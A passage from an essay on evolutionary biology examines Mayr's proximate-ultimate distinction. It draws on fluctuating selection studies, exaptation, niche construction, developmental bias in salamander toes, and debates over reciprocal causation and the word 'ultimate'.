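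The interval between catastrophes can determine whether a trait spreads. Suppose a trait reduces its bearers' reproduction by 1% in ordinary generations but makes them ten times as likely to survive a catastrophe. Each ordinary generation then multiplies the trait's odds (the ratio of bearers to non-bearers) by 0.99, and each catastrophe multiplies them by 10. If catastrophes come every 100 generations, the odds fall to about 37% of their starting value and then rise tenfold, so they increase 3.7-fold per cycle and the trait spreads. If catastrophes come every 1,000 generations, a trait that starts at 99% of the population falls to 0.4% before the next catastrophe, which raises it only to about 4%. The break-even interval is about 229 generations.

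A biologist who visited either population in an ordinary generation would measure the same 1% disadvantage. In the population where catastrophes come every 100 generations, this measurement would be correct for 99 generations out of 100 but would not help explain why the trait is common.

Mass extinctions are the extreme case. Thierry reports that lineages of Cretaceous molluscs tended to grow larger in ordinary geological times, but not during mass extinctions. A lineage may survive a mass extinction because it happens to have a trait that evolved for some other reason or for no reason.

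Thierry concludes that a unique event cannot produce an adaptation on its own. This is right about complicated traits, which selection has to build up over many rounds, but too strong for simple ones. A single drought could kill most of the small-beaked birds in a population and leave large beaks common for generations. The drought would be an ultimate cause of the large beaks, but nobody could discover that by studying what large beaks do in a normal year.

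### Selection on individuals and on whole lineages

A sexual female usually spends about half her offspring on sons, who bear no young themselves, while an asexual female produces only daughters. If both types raise the same number of offspring, the ratio of asexual to sexual individuals doubles every generation, and the asexual type could go from one in a million to half the population in about 20 generations. Measured over a few years, this advantage looks overwhelming, yet Thierry reports that less than 1% of living species are asexual.

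Thierry favours an explanation that involves a slower process. Asexual lineages do not reshuffle their genes, so they accumulate harmful mutations, adapt slowly when conditions change, and die out sooner than sexual ones. The few that exist now may not yet have met the event that will drive them extinct. Selection among species would then remove asexuality even though selection among individuals favoured it.

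The low percentage fits this account but does not establish it. Asexual species would also be rare if animals and plants could seldom switch to asexual reproduction, or if sex had benefits that appear within a few generations, such as resistance to parasites. The case does show that an explanation must specify exactly what it explains. The spread of asexual females within one population and the scarcity of asexual species are different facts, and a measurement of individual fitness bears directly only on the first.

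### Macaques and the value of rank

Macaque species differ in how strictly high-ranking animals dominate the others, and in whether they breed seasonally or year-round. Thierry and colleagues compared these traits across the macaque family tree. They found that the degree of dominance and the core of the social organisation could stay the same for several million years. Breeding seasonality did not follow the family tree, probably because macaques have moved between temperate and tropical climates more than once.

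The change in seasonality altered how much a male's rank affected his reproduction. When females breed all year, usually only one in a group is receptive at a time, and the top male has priority of access to her. When they breed in a short season, several are receptive at once and no male can monopolise them all. Rank can therefore matter more to a male's reproduction in a year-round breeder with a relaxed dominance hierarchy than in a seasonal breeder with a strict one.

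The present benefit of high rank in a macaque species depends partly on the climate it has lived in recently, whereas its pattern of dominance may be much older. A biologist who used today's benefit to explain the pattern could get the order of events backwards. Thierry explains the pattern's stability by arguing that dominance is tied to the whole network of social relationships and the individual characteristics behind it, so evolution cannot easily change it, whereas the breeding season is comparatively simple to change. This is plausible, and it would make the structure of the organism part of the explanation alongside selection. But selection might also have kept favouring the same degree of dominance for reasons unrelated to mating, and we cannot tell from stability alone which explanation is right.

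### How much selection changes from year to year

Biologists have measured selection repeatedly in the same wild populations, which gives some evidence of how often the continuity assumption fails. Their usual measure is the selection gradient, the change in relative fitness for each standard deviation of a trait, after allowing for the other traits in the analysis. If the gradient for body size is 0.2, an animal one standard deviation larger than average leaves about 20% more offspring than average.

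In *It's about time*, Siepielski, DiBattista and Carlson (2009) assembled 5,519 estimates of selection from 89 studies. They concluded that the strength of selection often varies considerably from year to year and that its direction changes frequently. If so, a selection gradient measured this year would be a poor guide even to last year's. They added, however, that sampling error might exaggerate the variation.

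Sampling error can greatly exaggerate how much selection varies from year to year. Suppose the true selection gradient is 0.1 every year, and each year's sample is small enough to give a standard error of 0.15. About a quarter of the yearly estimates will then be negative. In a five-year study, the chance of seeing at least one apparent reversal is roughly three in four, even though selection never changed.

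In *Directional selection in temporally replicated studies is remarkably consistent*, Morrissey and Hadfield (2012) reanalysed the data with methods that allow for sampling error. According to Kingsolver and colleagues, the results showed that it alone could account for about 90% of the variation over time. Differences between traits typically made up more than 85% of the remaining variation, which left little for changes in selection on the same trait. Morrissey and Hadfield still suspected that real fluctuations matter and that there are good reasons why the available data might not show them.

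The 85% figure depends on how researchers define their traits, a weakness that Kingsolver and colleagues identified. For example, two traits might have average gradients of 0.3 and −0.3, each varying from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.1. Differences between the traits would make up 90% of the variance, so selection would look very consistent. But researchers could reverse the sign of the second gradient by, for instance, recording how fast an insect develops instead of how long it takes. Both averages would then be 0.3, so the difference between traits would vanish and the measured consistency would fall to zero, even though the insects had not changed.

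Even so, Kingsolver and colleagues agreed that there is little evidence for frequent reversals in most natural populations. This was a substantial concession, because two of them, Siepielski and Carlson, had also written the 2009 survey.

#### Longer records

De Villemereuil and colleagues' study of breeding dates avoids some of these problems because it used measurements of individual animals rather than published estimates. It covered 39 populations of 21 species, over periods of 9 to 63 years. The relation between breeding date and reproductive success fluctuated in most populations, and models with fluctuations received about three quarters of the statistical support. But selection varied much more in strength than in direction, and reversals were common only where average selection was close to zero. In birds, selection generally favoured earlier breeding, with an average gradient of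 −0.17.

Their model shows how selection can stay steady while the environment does not. It assumes that reproductive success peaks at a best date and falls away on either side. With everything measured in standard deviations of breeding date,

selection gradient = (best date − average date) / (width² + 1)

where the width describes how gradually success falls away from the peak. Take a width of 3 and birds that breed, on average, two standard deviations later than they should. The gradient is −2/10, or −0.2. If a warm spring brings the best date forward by one standard deviation and the birds don't respond, the gradient becomes −0.3. If they all breed earlier by the same amount, it stays at −0.2.

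The birds in the study adjusted in this way to some extent. Among individuals that bred in consecutive years, changes in breeding date had a correlation of 0.25 with changes in the best date. A constant gradient is therefore evidence that animals' fit to their surroundings has stayed the same, but not that the surroundings themselves have.

Birds and mammals may also be unusually well buffered against a bad year. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Hopwood and colleagues (2025), in *Fluctuating selection among years in a wild insect*, studied field crickets, which live for one year, in a Spanish meadow. They tagged the adults, watched their burrows with up to 133 cameras and used DNA to count each cricket's offspring that reached adulthood. This count is much closer to total fitness than single components such as survival, which were the basis for about 98% of the estimates that Kingsolver and colleagues reviewed.

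The number of adult crickets ranged from 51 to 546. Selection on several of the eight traits varied substantially over the eight generations analysed, but it reversed for only one, the date on which the crickets became adult. Only three of the studies in the 2009 survey were about behaviour, according to the same article. There is thus least evidence of steady selection for the traits that the proximate-ultimate distinction most often concerns.

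Clear reversals of selection do occur. In one species of Darwin's finch, selection favoured large adults during drought, then changed direction after exceptionally wet weather. When Jonathan Losos and colleagues introduced a predator to small islands in the Bahamas, selection on the resident lizards first favoured longer legs, then shorter ones as the lizards took to the trees.

These records support the continuity assumption over years and decades, at least for the direction of selection, but they cannot support it over the thousands of generations in which most behaviour evolved. A 63-year study would miss an ice age, a move to a new continent or the arrival of a predator that has since died out.

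### Defining adaptation by present fitness

Hudson Reeve and Paul Sherman proposed in 1993 that biologists could avoid most of this trouble by leaving history out of the definition of adaptation. They defined an adaptation as the variant with the highest fitness among a specified set in a given environment. They thought many biologists want to know why one form prevails over its alternatives, and that comparing the fitness of those forms can answer this without reconstructing how the trait began.

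The proposal suits questions about what keeps a trait common, such as why warblers that fail to migrate stay rare. The answer still depends on past winters, but only those of the last few generations, and the field measurements suggest that the direction of selection is usually stable over that span.

Reeve and Sherman's definition does not address questions about origins. Under it, skull sutures would count as an adaptation for birth, and the turtles' response to light would stop being an adaptation wherever hotel lights misled them. Gould and Vrba had already answered a similar definition by Walter Bock, whose supporters liked it because they could test it by experiment. Gould and Vrba accepted the experiments but objected to using one word for both usefulness and history. They proposed calling any trait that is useful now an "aptation", whether it is an adaptation or an exaptation. The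 choice of word matters less than the claim a researcher makes with it, and one who adopts Reeve and Sherman's definition can avoid error by not treating "it is an adaptation" as a statement about the distant past.

### Evidence that comes from the past

Biologists can also test the third and fourth premises instead of assuming them. Darwin did so when he compared mammals with birds and reptiles. A comparison is most informative when a trait has evolved many times. For example, if unrelated birds repeatedly lost a habit after moving to cliffs, something about cliffs probably contributed to the loss.

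The method is much weaker when a trait has arisen only once, as Lauder, Leroi and Rose (1993) warned in *Adaptations and History*, because anything else that changed at about the same time could also be the explanation. They also pointed out that traits, performance and fitness can be genetically correlated in complicated ways, so that selection on one trait alters others. The same problem would arise with the pregnant females with high hormone levels if we compared species instead of individuals.

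Fossils can settle some questions that living animals cannot. In 1982 Gould and Vrba wrote that a small running dinosaur, ancestral to birds and covered in feathers, would show that early feathers were not adaptations for flight. Since the 1990s palaeontologists in China have found several feathered dinosaurs that could not fly. They were related to the ancestors of birds and were not necessarily ancestors themselves, but they make it very likely that feathers came before flight. The fossils do not show whether the first feathers served for warmth, display or something else.

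Molecules also preserve traces of earlier uses. Mammals make the sugar in milk with the help of a protein called alpha-lactalbumin. Its sequence closely resembles that of lysozyme, an enzyme in tears, mucus and egg white that kills bacteria by dissolving their cell walls. A spare copy of the lysozyme gene probably changed and took on a new role. Measuring how milk benefits young mammals would not have suggested this history.

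Allen and Bekoff recommend a stricter standard for claiming that natural selection designed a trait for a use. Under it, a biologist must show that the trait has that function and that selection modified it to perform the function better than ancestral versions did. The black heron's posture might qualify as designed for fishing, but its wings would not. Biologists will often lack the evidence to meet this standard.

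When present effects are an unreliable guide to past selection, biologists can look for other evidence, as Gould and Vrba argued when colleagues complained that origins were too hard to study. For skull sutures, comparisons between species showed that the inference fails and gave a better answer to the same historical question. Thierry therefore goes too far in taking the failures of the continuity assumption as one reason to drop the proximate-ultimate dichotomy altogether. The criticism does count against biologists who stop investigating once they have measured a benefit.

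Direct evidence of past selection is now plentiful for one species, humans. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) looked for gene variants that had become steadily more or less common. Migration and mixing between populations can also change how common a variant is, so they tested whether constant selection predicted the differences in frequency better than population structure alone. Their data came from 15,836 people who lived over a span of 18,000 years and 6,438 modern people. A test for a trend in one direction tends to miss variants that selection favoured in one period and opposed in the next, so the results can't show how often selection reversed.

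Ancient DNA shows selection on hundreds of genes within the last 10,000 years, according to the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*. More than half of these genes have known links to disease risk or other traits today, but it is not yet clear what made each one advantageous in prehistory. Researchers can establish that a variant spread by selection without assuming continuity between its past and present effects, but they need that assumption if they use its effects in living people to explain why it spread.

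## When mechanisms shape the selection that acts on them

Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) argue in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* that the migration of warblers from New Hampshire is an unusually easy case for Mayr's distinction, because the seasons affect which birds survive but are not affected by the birds. A biologist explaining migration can therefore take winter as given.

Migration is a convenient example in other ways too. It is demanding, so it very probably has a selective explanation. The ancestors of birds probably did not migrate, so it is fairly clear what needs explaining. And a physiologist can learn how day length affects a warbler's hormones without knowing why selection favoured that response. In a note, Laland and colleagues doubt that even migration is quite this simple. They point out that animals can migrate without flying, so the ancestors of birds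 might have migrated after all, and that some birds seem to learn part of the habit from others.

Many animals produce some of the selection that acts on their own species, so mechanisms inside individuals help determine what selection favours. Laland and his colleagues think Mayr's scheme leads biologists to overlook this.

### The peacock's tail

A peahen looks over several males and mates with one. Her eyes, brain and earlier experience provide the proximate explanation of her choice. If many hens refuse short-tailed males, those males father fewer chicks than long-tailed males do, and long tails spread. The mechanism that explains the hen's behaviour is therefore also a source of selection on the males.

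Some invented figures show how much can depend on the hens. Suppose long-tailed males are 20% less likely than short-tailed males to survive to the breeding season, and half the surviving males have long tails. Each hen mates once. Choosy hens accept only long-tailed males, and the other hens mate at random.

| Choosy hens per 100 | Matings with long-tailed males | Matings with short-tailed males | Fitness of long-tailed males relative to short-tailed |
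|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 60 | 40 | 1.20 |
| 50 | 75 | 25 | 2.40 |

Long tails become an advantage once about 11 hens in 100 are choosy. Suppose hens become choosy partly through experience, and a change in how they grow up reduces the number of choosy hens from 20 in 100 to 5. Selection then turns against long tails, although the hens' genes have not changed. Laland and colleagues make the general point that selection on males depends on the hens' actual preferences, which depend on the hens' development as well as their genes.

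The males' tails also affect the evolution of the hens' preferences. *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process* (Svensson, 2017) describes a model that began with the geneticist Ronald Fisher. A hen that prefers long tails tends to mate with a long-tailed male, so her chicks tend to inherit genes for both the preference and the tail. As long tails spread, the genes for the preference spread with them. More hens then prefer long tails, which gives long-tailed males an even greater advantage. Under some conditions this becomes a runaway process, and both long tails and the preference for them become universal.

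Laland and his colleagues call this reciprocal causation, meaning that organisms change the selection acting on them and are changed by it in turn. They define it as A causing B and B subsequently causing A. There is no paradox because the second effect comes later. A hen's choice this spring affects the tails of the next generation.

It can be hard to tell where such a cycle began. A mutation might have lengthened some males' tails, a new environment might have changed what hens preferred, or hens might already have had a sensory bias towards large, conspicuous objects. Biologists can test these possibilities against each other. In the last two cases, a feature of the hens' perception or development started the process, so an account of the evolution of long tails would be incomplete without it.

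The hen's preference is a proximate cause of her choice and part of the ultimate explanation of the male's long tail. It can be both because her choice and the frequency of long tails among males are different things to explain.

### Animals that alter their surroundings

Niche construction occurs when organisms alter an environment in ways that change selection on themselves or on other species. Earthworms are a standard example. Their burrowing and feeding change the structure and chemistry of the soil, which affects how well a given set of water-balance organs serves a worm. The soil outlasts the worms that altered it, so selection on worms can depend on what their ancestors did. Laland and colleagues call such a legacy "ecological inheritance".

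A biologist could still explain the worms' organs by describing the soil without saying where it came from. This would explain why one form of the organ did better than another in that soil, but not why worms evolved in that kind of soil rather than the kind that would have existed without them.

The changes organisms make to their surroundings need not benefit them. People who cleared land for crops created places for mosquitoes to breed, which exposed people to more malaria. Selection then favoured gene variants that protect against the disease. People also altered their surroundings again in response, for example by using the insecticide DDT.

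Niche construction can also keep selection steady. Birds' nests, termite mounds and mammals' burrows vary less in temperature than the air outside. Laland and colleagues argue that when organisms maintain suitable conditions for their descendants, inherited traits are more likely to remain useful. If so, niche construction sometimes supports the continuity assumption, because the animals keep the present similar to the past. Behaviour can have a similar effect without changing the environment. Svensson mentions *Anolis* lizards that move to warmer spots when it is cold, which weakens selection for bodies that tolerate cold.

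### Toes that development removes

Selection can favour only variants that exist. Developmental bias, the tendency of development to produce some variants more readily than others, can therefore affect the course of evolution even if organisms do not influence their environment.

Suppose that either of two mutations, A and B, would help an animal. A gives a 5% advantage and B gives 10%. Most new mutations disappear by chance, even useful ones, and each new copy of B is roughly twice as likely to survive as each new copy of A. But if A arises ten times as often, it will still be the first to become established about five times out of six. The relative advantages of A and B would not explain this result, because they favour B.

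Scholl and Pigliucci discuss a well-documented case from Pere Alberch and Emily Gale's 1985 work on amphibians. Various salamanders and frogs have lost some of their toe bones. Alberch and Gale found that species within each group tended to lose bones in a similar pattern, but that the pattern differed between salamanders and frogs. This suggested that how the foot develops in each group affected which bones were lost.

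Alberch and Gale tested the idea on embryos of the axolotl, a large Mexican salamander. A limb begins as a small bud of cells. They treated the buds with colchicine, a drug that stops cells from dividing, so the feet developed from fewer cells. The treated feet lacked several bones and looked almost exactly like the normal feet of *Hemidactylium scutatum*, a smaller species. A single change in development had reproduced differences that might have looked like several separate adaptations.

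If selection favoured a smaller body in the ancestors of *Hemidactylium*, the missing bones could be a by-product. Scholl and Pigliucci think this makes a separate selective explanation of the foot redundant, though it does not disprove one. That seems fair, because the experiment shows that a small limb bud is enough to produce the pattern but cannot show what happened in the ancestors of a living species. Anyone who believes that selection also favoured the loss of those particular bones now needs evidence, such as a measured advantage in walking.

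Alberch offered a similar explanation of why St Bernards often have an extra toe on the hind foot and poodles never do. He proposed that a limb bud above a certain size tends to form another toe, and that only large breeds reach that size. Others had suggested that the toe helps the dogs in deep snow. Alberch's explanation is plausible, but it lacks the experimental support of the salamander work.

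The example Laland and colleagues emphasise is less secure. Sticklebacks that colonised lakes after the last ice age have repeatedly lost their pelvic bones. One explanation is that a gene controlling the pelvis is unusually prone to mutation, so the same change kept arising in separate lakes. Another is that the fish brought the relevant gene variants with them from the sea. Laland and colleagues accept that the second may be tenable and insist only that biologists should consider both.

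### Do mechanisms cause evolutionary change?

Critics have used cases like these to support three claims:

1. Mechanisms in individuals help to cause evolutionary change.
2. Ultimate explanations must therefore mention mechanisms.
3. Biologists should therefore drop the proximate-ultimate distinction.

Hardly anyone disputes that mechanisms help to cause evolutionary change. Laland wrote an appraisal of niche construction with four sceptics, including Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West. They agreed that niche construction clearly occurs, but disagreed about whether it has profound implications for evolutionary theory or poses no problem for it. Haig thought that few biologists would deny that development plays a role in evolution, or that organisms alter their environments and so change later selection.

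Those who agree on this still disagree about how large the role is. On a modest view, development turns genetic differences into bodily differences, and selection then acts on those. Even someone who believed that genes fix every detail of an organism could accept that. Laland and colleagues make the stronger claim that development also introduces useful novelties and helps to determine the direction and rate of evolution. The salamander example supports part of this claim, since development seems to have affected which bones the salamanders lost, but it does not show that development often produces changes that are already useful.

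#### Can selection and niche construction cause each other?

Hazelwood (2023), in *An Emerging Dilemma for Reciprocal Causation*, objects to one way of stating the argument. Organisms and environments uncontroversially affect each other, as when a person builds a fire and the fire warms them. But some advocates also claim that the processes of niche construction and natural selection cause each other. Hazelwood replies that natural selection in a population consists of what happens to its members, including what they do to their surroundings, so niche construction is part of selection and cannot also be its cause.

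A person's total cholesterol, for example, includes low-density cholesterol, so changing the low-density part while holding the rest fixed must change the total. The low-density part helps make up the total rather than causing it. Hazelwood nevertheless counts niche construction as an evolutionary process, because what one animal does to its surroundings can affect which traits later become common.

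The argument is persuasive when the building and the selection happen at the same time, as when a new dam immediately helps some beavers more than others. It is less persuasive about the earthworms. Worms that altered the soil centuries ago are not in today's population, and their burrowing is not part of current selection. It seems reasonable to call their burrowing an earlier cause of that selection.

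Rama (2024), in *Explanatory Domains and Reciprocal Causation*, keeps two kinds of explanation but recognises only one kind of cause. Like Ariew, Rama treats explanations of populations as statistical, and holds that every cause of evolution acts on individuals. In Rama's example, a cat climbs a lemon tree to visit the cat next door. The visit may produce kittens and so change the population, but the cat interacts with the tree and the other cat rather than with evolution itself.

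On this view, reciprocal causation is entirely proximate. A peahen responds to a peacock, and her response affects how many chicks he has. Biologists can then describe the effect of many such encounters on the frequency of long tails. Rama is right that saying "development interacts with evolution" is misleading, since it invites the unanswerable question of how much of a trait is due to each. But the argument about peacocks still holds, because the hens' preferences affected which tails became common, whether or not selection itself is a cause.

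### When an explanation has to mention the mechanism

Even when mechanisms shape selection, an ultimate explanation does not always have to mention them. An explanation can leave out a cause without denying its effect. For example, the usual explanation of scurvy is a lack of vitamin C, which leaves out the role of collagen.

Scholl and Pigliucci think Mayr could leave out development because he assumed, though he rarely said so, that variation is abundant, small and undirected. If that is true, slightly longer and slightly shorter tails, for instance, are always available. Selection can then move the population in either direction by small steps, so selection explains the direction it takes. Darwin had seen the importance of this, writing that if selection consisted only of separating out a very distinct variety and breeding from it, the principle would hardly be worth noticing.

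When the assumption fails, development has to be part of the explanation. Scholl and Pigliucci mention a goat born with paralysed front legs that learned to hop on its hind legs. Dissection after its death showed that several parts of its body had developed in ways that suited this gait. If two-legged goats had evolved from such a beginning, the first step would have been large and useful, and an account of selection alone would have missed how it arose.

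The same authors think that Laland and his colleagues chose the wrong test by asking whether causation is reciprocal. All organisms affect their surroundings to some extent, so the test would require biologists to mention feedback even where it makes no difference. It would also miss the salamanders, because their development affected which feet could evolve, and this required no feedback from the environment.

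Scholl and Pigliucci are right to ask what made a difference in each case, but the character of variation does not always show this. Even if peacocks' tails vary by tiny amounts in both directions, biologists have to mention the hens' preferences to explain why tails grew longer, because those preferences determined what selection favoured. Scholl and Pigliucci allow for this in their discussion of niche construction, where they say that an explanation should include an organism's effect on its environment if evolution would have gone differently without it.

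#### Drawing the causes

Causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects, can be used to check what an explanation can leave out. If X affects Z only through Y, then once we know Y, knowing X doesn't help us predict Z. Laland and colleagues draw Mayr's view as such a graph, in which a parent's body affects the next generation only by affecting which genes are passed on. If that is right, then among offspring with the same genes and similar surroundings, those of heavy mothers should be no heavier than those of light mothers. If they are heavier, perhaps because heavy mothers feed them better, the graph is missing an arrow from the mother's body to her offspring's.

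The philosopher Jun Otsuka has used causal graphs to work out how causal relations in the lives of individuals affect a population's response to selection. An invented example shows why the extra arrows in these graphs matter. Suppose that mothers after selection are on average 1 gram heavier than females were before it, and that the genes they pass on would alone make the next generation 0.25 grams heavier.

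| Effect of each extra gram of mother on her offspring, apart from genes | Change in the next generation's average weight |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 grams heavier |
| 0.2 grams heavier, because she feeds them better | 0.45 grams heavier |
| 0.3 grams lighter, because she has more young and feeds each one less | 0.05 grams lighter |

Selection on the mothers is the same in every row, but in the last row the next generation is lighter. A biologist who knew only about the selection and the genes would predict a change in the wrong direction.

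Feedback makes such graphs harder to use. Svensson warns that the usual statistical methods cannot yet handle some causal structures, including graphs with loops, and considers experiments a safer way to establish what causes what. Drawing each generation separately removes some loops, since this year's matings affect next year's chicks rather than this year's parents, but researchers still need data on several generations.

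### Should biologists drop the distinction?

Biologists can distinguish an ultimate explanation from a proximate one even when the ultimate explanation has to mention a mechanism. Dickins and Barton's reply about punishment, that anyone who describes feedback between mechanisms and selection is already telling them apart, also applies to peacocks. Gardner, in *Ultimate explanations concern the adaptive rationale for organism design*, also keeps both kinds of explanation and holds that they complement each other. In Gardner's terms, a hen's preference is part of the mechanism of mating, and the male's tail is for attracting hens.

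Laland and colleagues reply that they never denied this, and that they had described the hens' preference as the ultimate explanation of the tail. They argue that biologists don't need Mayr's terms to give such an explanation, because "mechanism", "function" and "evolutionary history" are less ambiguous. They consider it vital to keep these ideas separate, including where causation is reciprocal.

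Their original article had already divided Mayr's position into two parts. They accept that proximate and ultimate explanations are not rivals, and that biologists will always need different answers to "how" and "why" questions. They reject the further claim that an ultimate explanation cannot include development or any other proximate process, and that it can concern only biological evolution. This restriction does not follow from the distinction, though people often assume it does, because two questions can differ even when the same fact helps to answer both.

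Scholl and Pigliucci reach much the same position while defending the distinction. Their "lean" version separates questions about how a mechanism works from questions about the evolutionary processes that produced it, and leaves open which causes belong in the answers. Laland and his colleagues could accept nearly all of this under different names. In the title of their 2011 article they ask whether Mayr's dichotomy is still useful, but their argument gives biologists no reason to stop separating the two questions. It gives them a reason to drop the restriction on which causes belong in the answers, and perhaps the words "proximate" and "ultimate".

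Gardner's more practical worry is that reciprocal causation would leave biologists with a "tangled mess of causation". Laland and his colleagues answer that theories of sexual selection and of coevolution between species already deal with feedback, often with linked equations for the things that affect each other. Researchers have to decide how far back to trace causes whether or not causation is reciprocal.

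#### Did the distinction hold research back?

Svensson uses the same successes to argue, against Laland and his colleagues, that Mayr's distinction can hardly have stopped biologists from seeing feedback, since they have studied it for so long. Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio, for example, depends on feedback. When males are scarce, the average son has more offspring than the average daughter, so selection favours parents who produce sons. As sons become more common, the advantage shrinks. Biologists have since found similar effects in many other traits and studied how predators and prey, or parasites and hosts, change the selection on each other. Mayr himself described behaviour as a pacemaker of evolution, because an animal that takes up a new way of life exposes its body to new selection.

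Laland and colleagues acknowledge this work but say that most of it links genes directly to fitness and skips the animal's development. Svensson agrees that including development would probably produce new insights, but says it has been left out because feedback is hard enough to study in adults alone. Svensson also denies that developmental bias is foreign to standard theory. Geneticists already measure how much traits vary together, and know that populations tend to evolve most easily in the directions in which they vary most.

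The two sides could make more progress on this by testing predictions than by arguing about terms. Laland and his colleagues describe a standard account in which new variants usually appear in single individuals and differ between populations. They contrast it with an account in which a new environment can produce the same useful variant in many individuals at once, and genetic change follows. They also expect some genes to mutate in the same way repeatedly in isolated populations. Svensson's reply suggests that standard theory could accommodate such findings, but biologists would still learn how often development gives evolution a direction.

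It is harder to test whether Mayr's distinction delayed that research. Besides Mayr's 1984 remark about critics who wanted Darwinians to explain development, Scholl and Pigliucci quote the geneticist Bruce Wallace. He wrote in 1986 that embryologists need not explain how an organism's development might affect the evolution of developmental programs, because it does so only through reproductive success. The quotations are good evidence that prominent biologists used the distinction, or something very like it, as a bad argument for dismissing the subject. They are weaker evidence that other biologists would have started sooner without the distinction, since following a trait from the embryo to the next generation in a wild population would have been just as difficult.

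## Whether "ultimate" ranks one question above the other

Mayr called the four causes of the warbler's migration "equally legitimate", but he labelled two of them "ultimate", which sounds superior. In ordinary English an ultimate goal matters more than an immediate one, and an ultimate authority can overrule all others. Since about 1990 critics have objected that the word encourages biologists to treat evolutionary questions as the deeper ones.

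The supposed ranking could be any of four claims:

- Time: ultimate causes lie farther back than proximate ones.
- Completeness: an ultimate explanation leaves less of the behaviour unexplained.
- Importance: ultimate questions matter more.
- Research priority: biologists should spend more of their effort on ultimate questions.

### What follows from the definition

Only the claim about time has any basis in the definition, and it holds usually but not always. For example, selection last winter (an ultimate cause) is more recent than the early development of a three-year-old bird (a proximate cause).

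The word "ultimate" also suggests a stopping point. Thierry points out that the opposite of "proximal" should be "distal", which is a relative term, whereas "ultimate" is absolute. Selection does not end the chain of causes. The winters that killed late-leaving warblers had their own causes in the climate and the tilt of the Earth. Laland and colleagues remark that a researcher could trace any event back to the big bang.

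Whether an explanation is complete depends on what needs explaining. *The Last Word On Ultimate Explanations?*, a short essay, gives the example of why people cannot hold their breath until they die. The ultimate explanation is that we need oxygen to survive, and the proximate one is partly that carbon dioxide builds up in the body. Swimmers who breathe hard and fast before a dive flush out carbon dioxide, and some faint underwater before they feel any need to come up. Of the two explanations, only the proximate one accounts for the missing urge to breathe, but it does not explain why nearly everyone has the breathing reflex.

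Bergman and Beehner make a similar point in *Leveling with Tinbergen*, using stones that a series of sieves has sorted into piles by size. Someone might ask why a stone in one pile is the size it is. The answer might be the breakage and erosion that shaped the stone, or it might be the mesh that let only stones of that size into the pile, which a full account of the erosion would not include.

Which question is more important depends on the purpose of the person asking. A conservationist who wants to keep hatchling turtles away from a hotel needs to know that they crawl towards bright light. Another who wants to know whether turtles will evolve a different response needs to study inherited variation and survival. The definitions of "proximate" and "ultimate" include neither purpose, so they neither rank the two questions nor make them equally important. In their textbook *The Behavior of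 Animals*, Bolhuis, Giraldeau and Hogan (2022) say that all four of Tinbergen's questions are equally important. That is a sensible policy for a textbook, but it is a judgement about the subject and does not follow from the meanings of the terms.

Which question to study first depends on what biologists already know and what they could find out next. For birds that breed in the rains, biologists could suggest many plausible advantages of the timing but didn't know the physiology behind it. The situation is more like the reverse for people who pay to punish strangers. Experimenters can produce the behaviour in an afternoon, but theorists still disagree about how punishers first spread.

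Sometimes it also helps to ask about function before asking about mechanism. Some birds store food for a few hours and others for months, and Bolhuis, Giraldeau and Hogan describe how this difference led researchers to compare the spatial memory of birds that store food with that of birds that don't. MacDougall-Shackleton (2011), in *The levels of analysis revisited*, adds that assuming the heart had a function no doubt helped people discover that it works as a pump. These are good reasons to think about function early, but they don't make it the higher question, since researchers in both cases wanted to learn how something works.

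### Where the suspicion came from

*The proximate and the ultimate* (Dewsbury, 1999) connects the distinction with Aristotle's four causes, which teachers usually explain with a statue. The marble is the material cause, the shape is the formal cause, the sculptor is the efficient cause, and the statue's purpose is the final cause. Aristotle separated them because he thought earlier philosophers had each emphasised one kind at the expense of the rest.

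Modern biologists reject the idea that nature has a built-in purpose. But Dewsbury suggests that people find comfort and closure in purposes, and that "the ultimate" now provides some of that closure. This psychological conjecture would explain why someone who has found a behaviour's adaptive advantage may feel that no further question remains. Dewsbury still considers adaptive significance fundamentally different from a final cause.

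Mayr's career gave critics another reason for suspicion. He had separated the two kinds of cause in his own research long before he wrote about them as a philosopher, and between the two he became one of the main spokesmen for evolutionary biology. He helped to found its professional society and edited its journal. In 1961, the year of the warbler article, he became director of Harvard's Museum of Comparative Zoology. Molecular biology was then attracting much of the money and many of the best students. In 1963 Mayr defended the older branches in a short *Science* article called "The New versus the Classical in Biology".

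Several commentators, including Haig, suspect that Mayr chose the word "ultimate" partly for political reasons. Laland and colleagues quote Haig's remark that "ultimate valorizes the evolutionary over the merely proximate", and add that this has become counterproductive, if it was ever justified. The suspicion is reasonable, but Mayr took the word from Baker and Lack, who were writing about breeding seasons, so politics can explain at most why he kept and promoted it. Mayr was also speaking for a field under pressure, and mainly needed to show that other fields could not answer its questions. He could do that by keeping the two questions separate, without ranking one above the other.

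#### Wilson's forecast

In 1975 Edward O. Wilson, an ant specialist at Harvard, published *Sociobiology: The New Synthesis*. The biologist Conrad Waddington reviewed it in The New York Review of Books and described how Wilson expected the study of behaviour to develop. A theory of how brain cells work together would be at one end, with sociobiology and the study of behaviour in relation to ecology at the other. Ethology and physiological psychology would form a bridge between them.

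Wilson predicted that neurophysiology would cannibalise ethology from one side, and sociobiology and behavioural ecology from the other. *Beyond Controversy?* (Stuhrmann, 2026) reports that this prediction alienated some students of animal behaviour. John Crook dismissed the announcement of a new discipline as a "political game", and Robert Hinde, a Cambridge ethologist, called it "sales talk".

Wilson's forecast ranked fields, but it did not put ultimate questions above proximate ones. Neurophysiology, one of the two fields he predicted would win, studies mechanisms, which are proximate causes. He expected the losers to be researchers who investigated the causes of behaviour by watching and testing whole animals, as Tinbergen did when he put lead weights in gulls' eggshells.

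Like Mayr, Wilson was partly defending his own kind of biology. According to *Sociobiology on Screen*, he recalled in his autobiography that molecular biology, represented by James Watson, had seemed a threat to evolutionary biology. Levallois (2017) sees Wilson's project as one of several attempts to protect the naturalist tradition from laboratory science. In the late 1940s, the behavioural geneticist J. Paul Scott had already used "sociobiology" for an alliance in which fieldworkers would adopt more of the laboratory's rigour. Given this history, it is understandable that laboratory scientists and ethologists took the word "ultimate" as a claim to superiority. But the distinction could be sound whatever the motives of the people who used it.

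### The trouble with "levels"

Critics of "ultimate" also worried about the word "levels", which Paul Sherman used in his 1988 article "The levels of analysis". Sherman wanted biologists to stop treating hypotheses as alternatives when they answer different questions.

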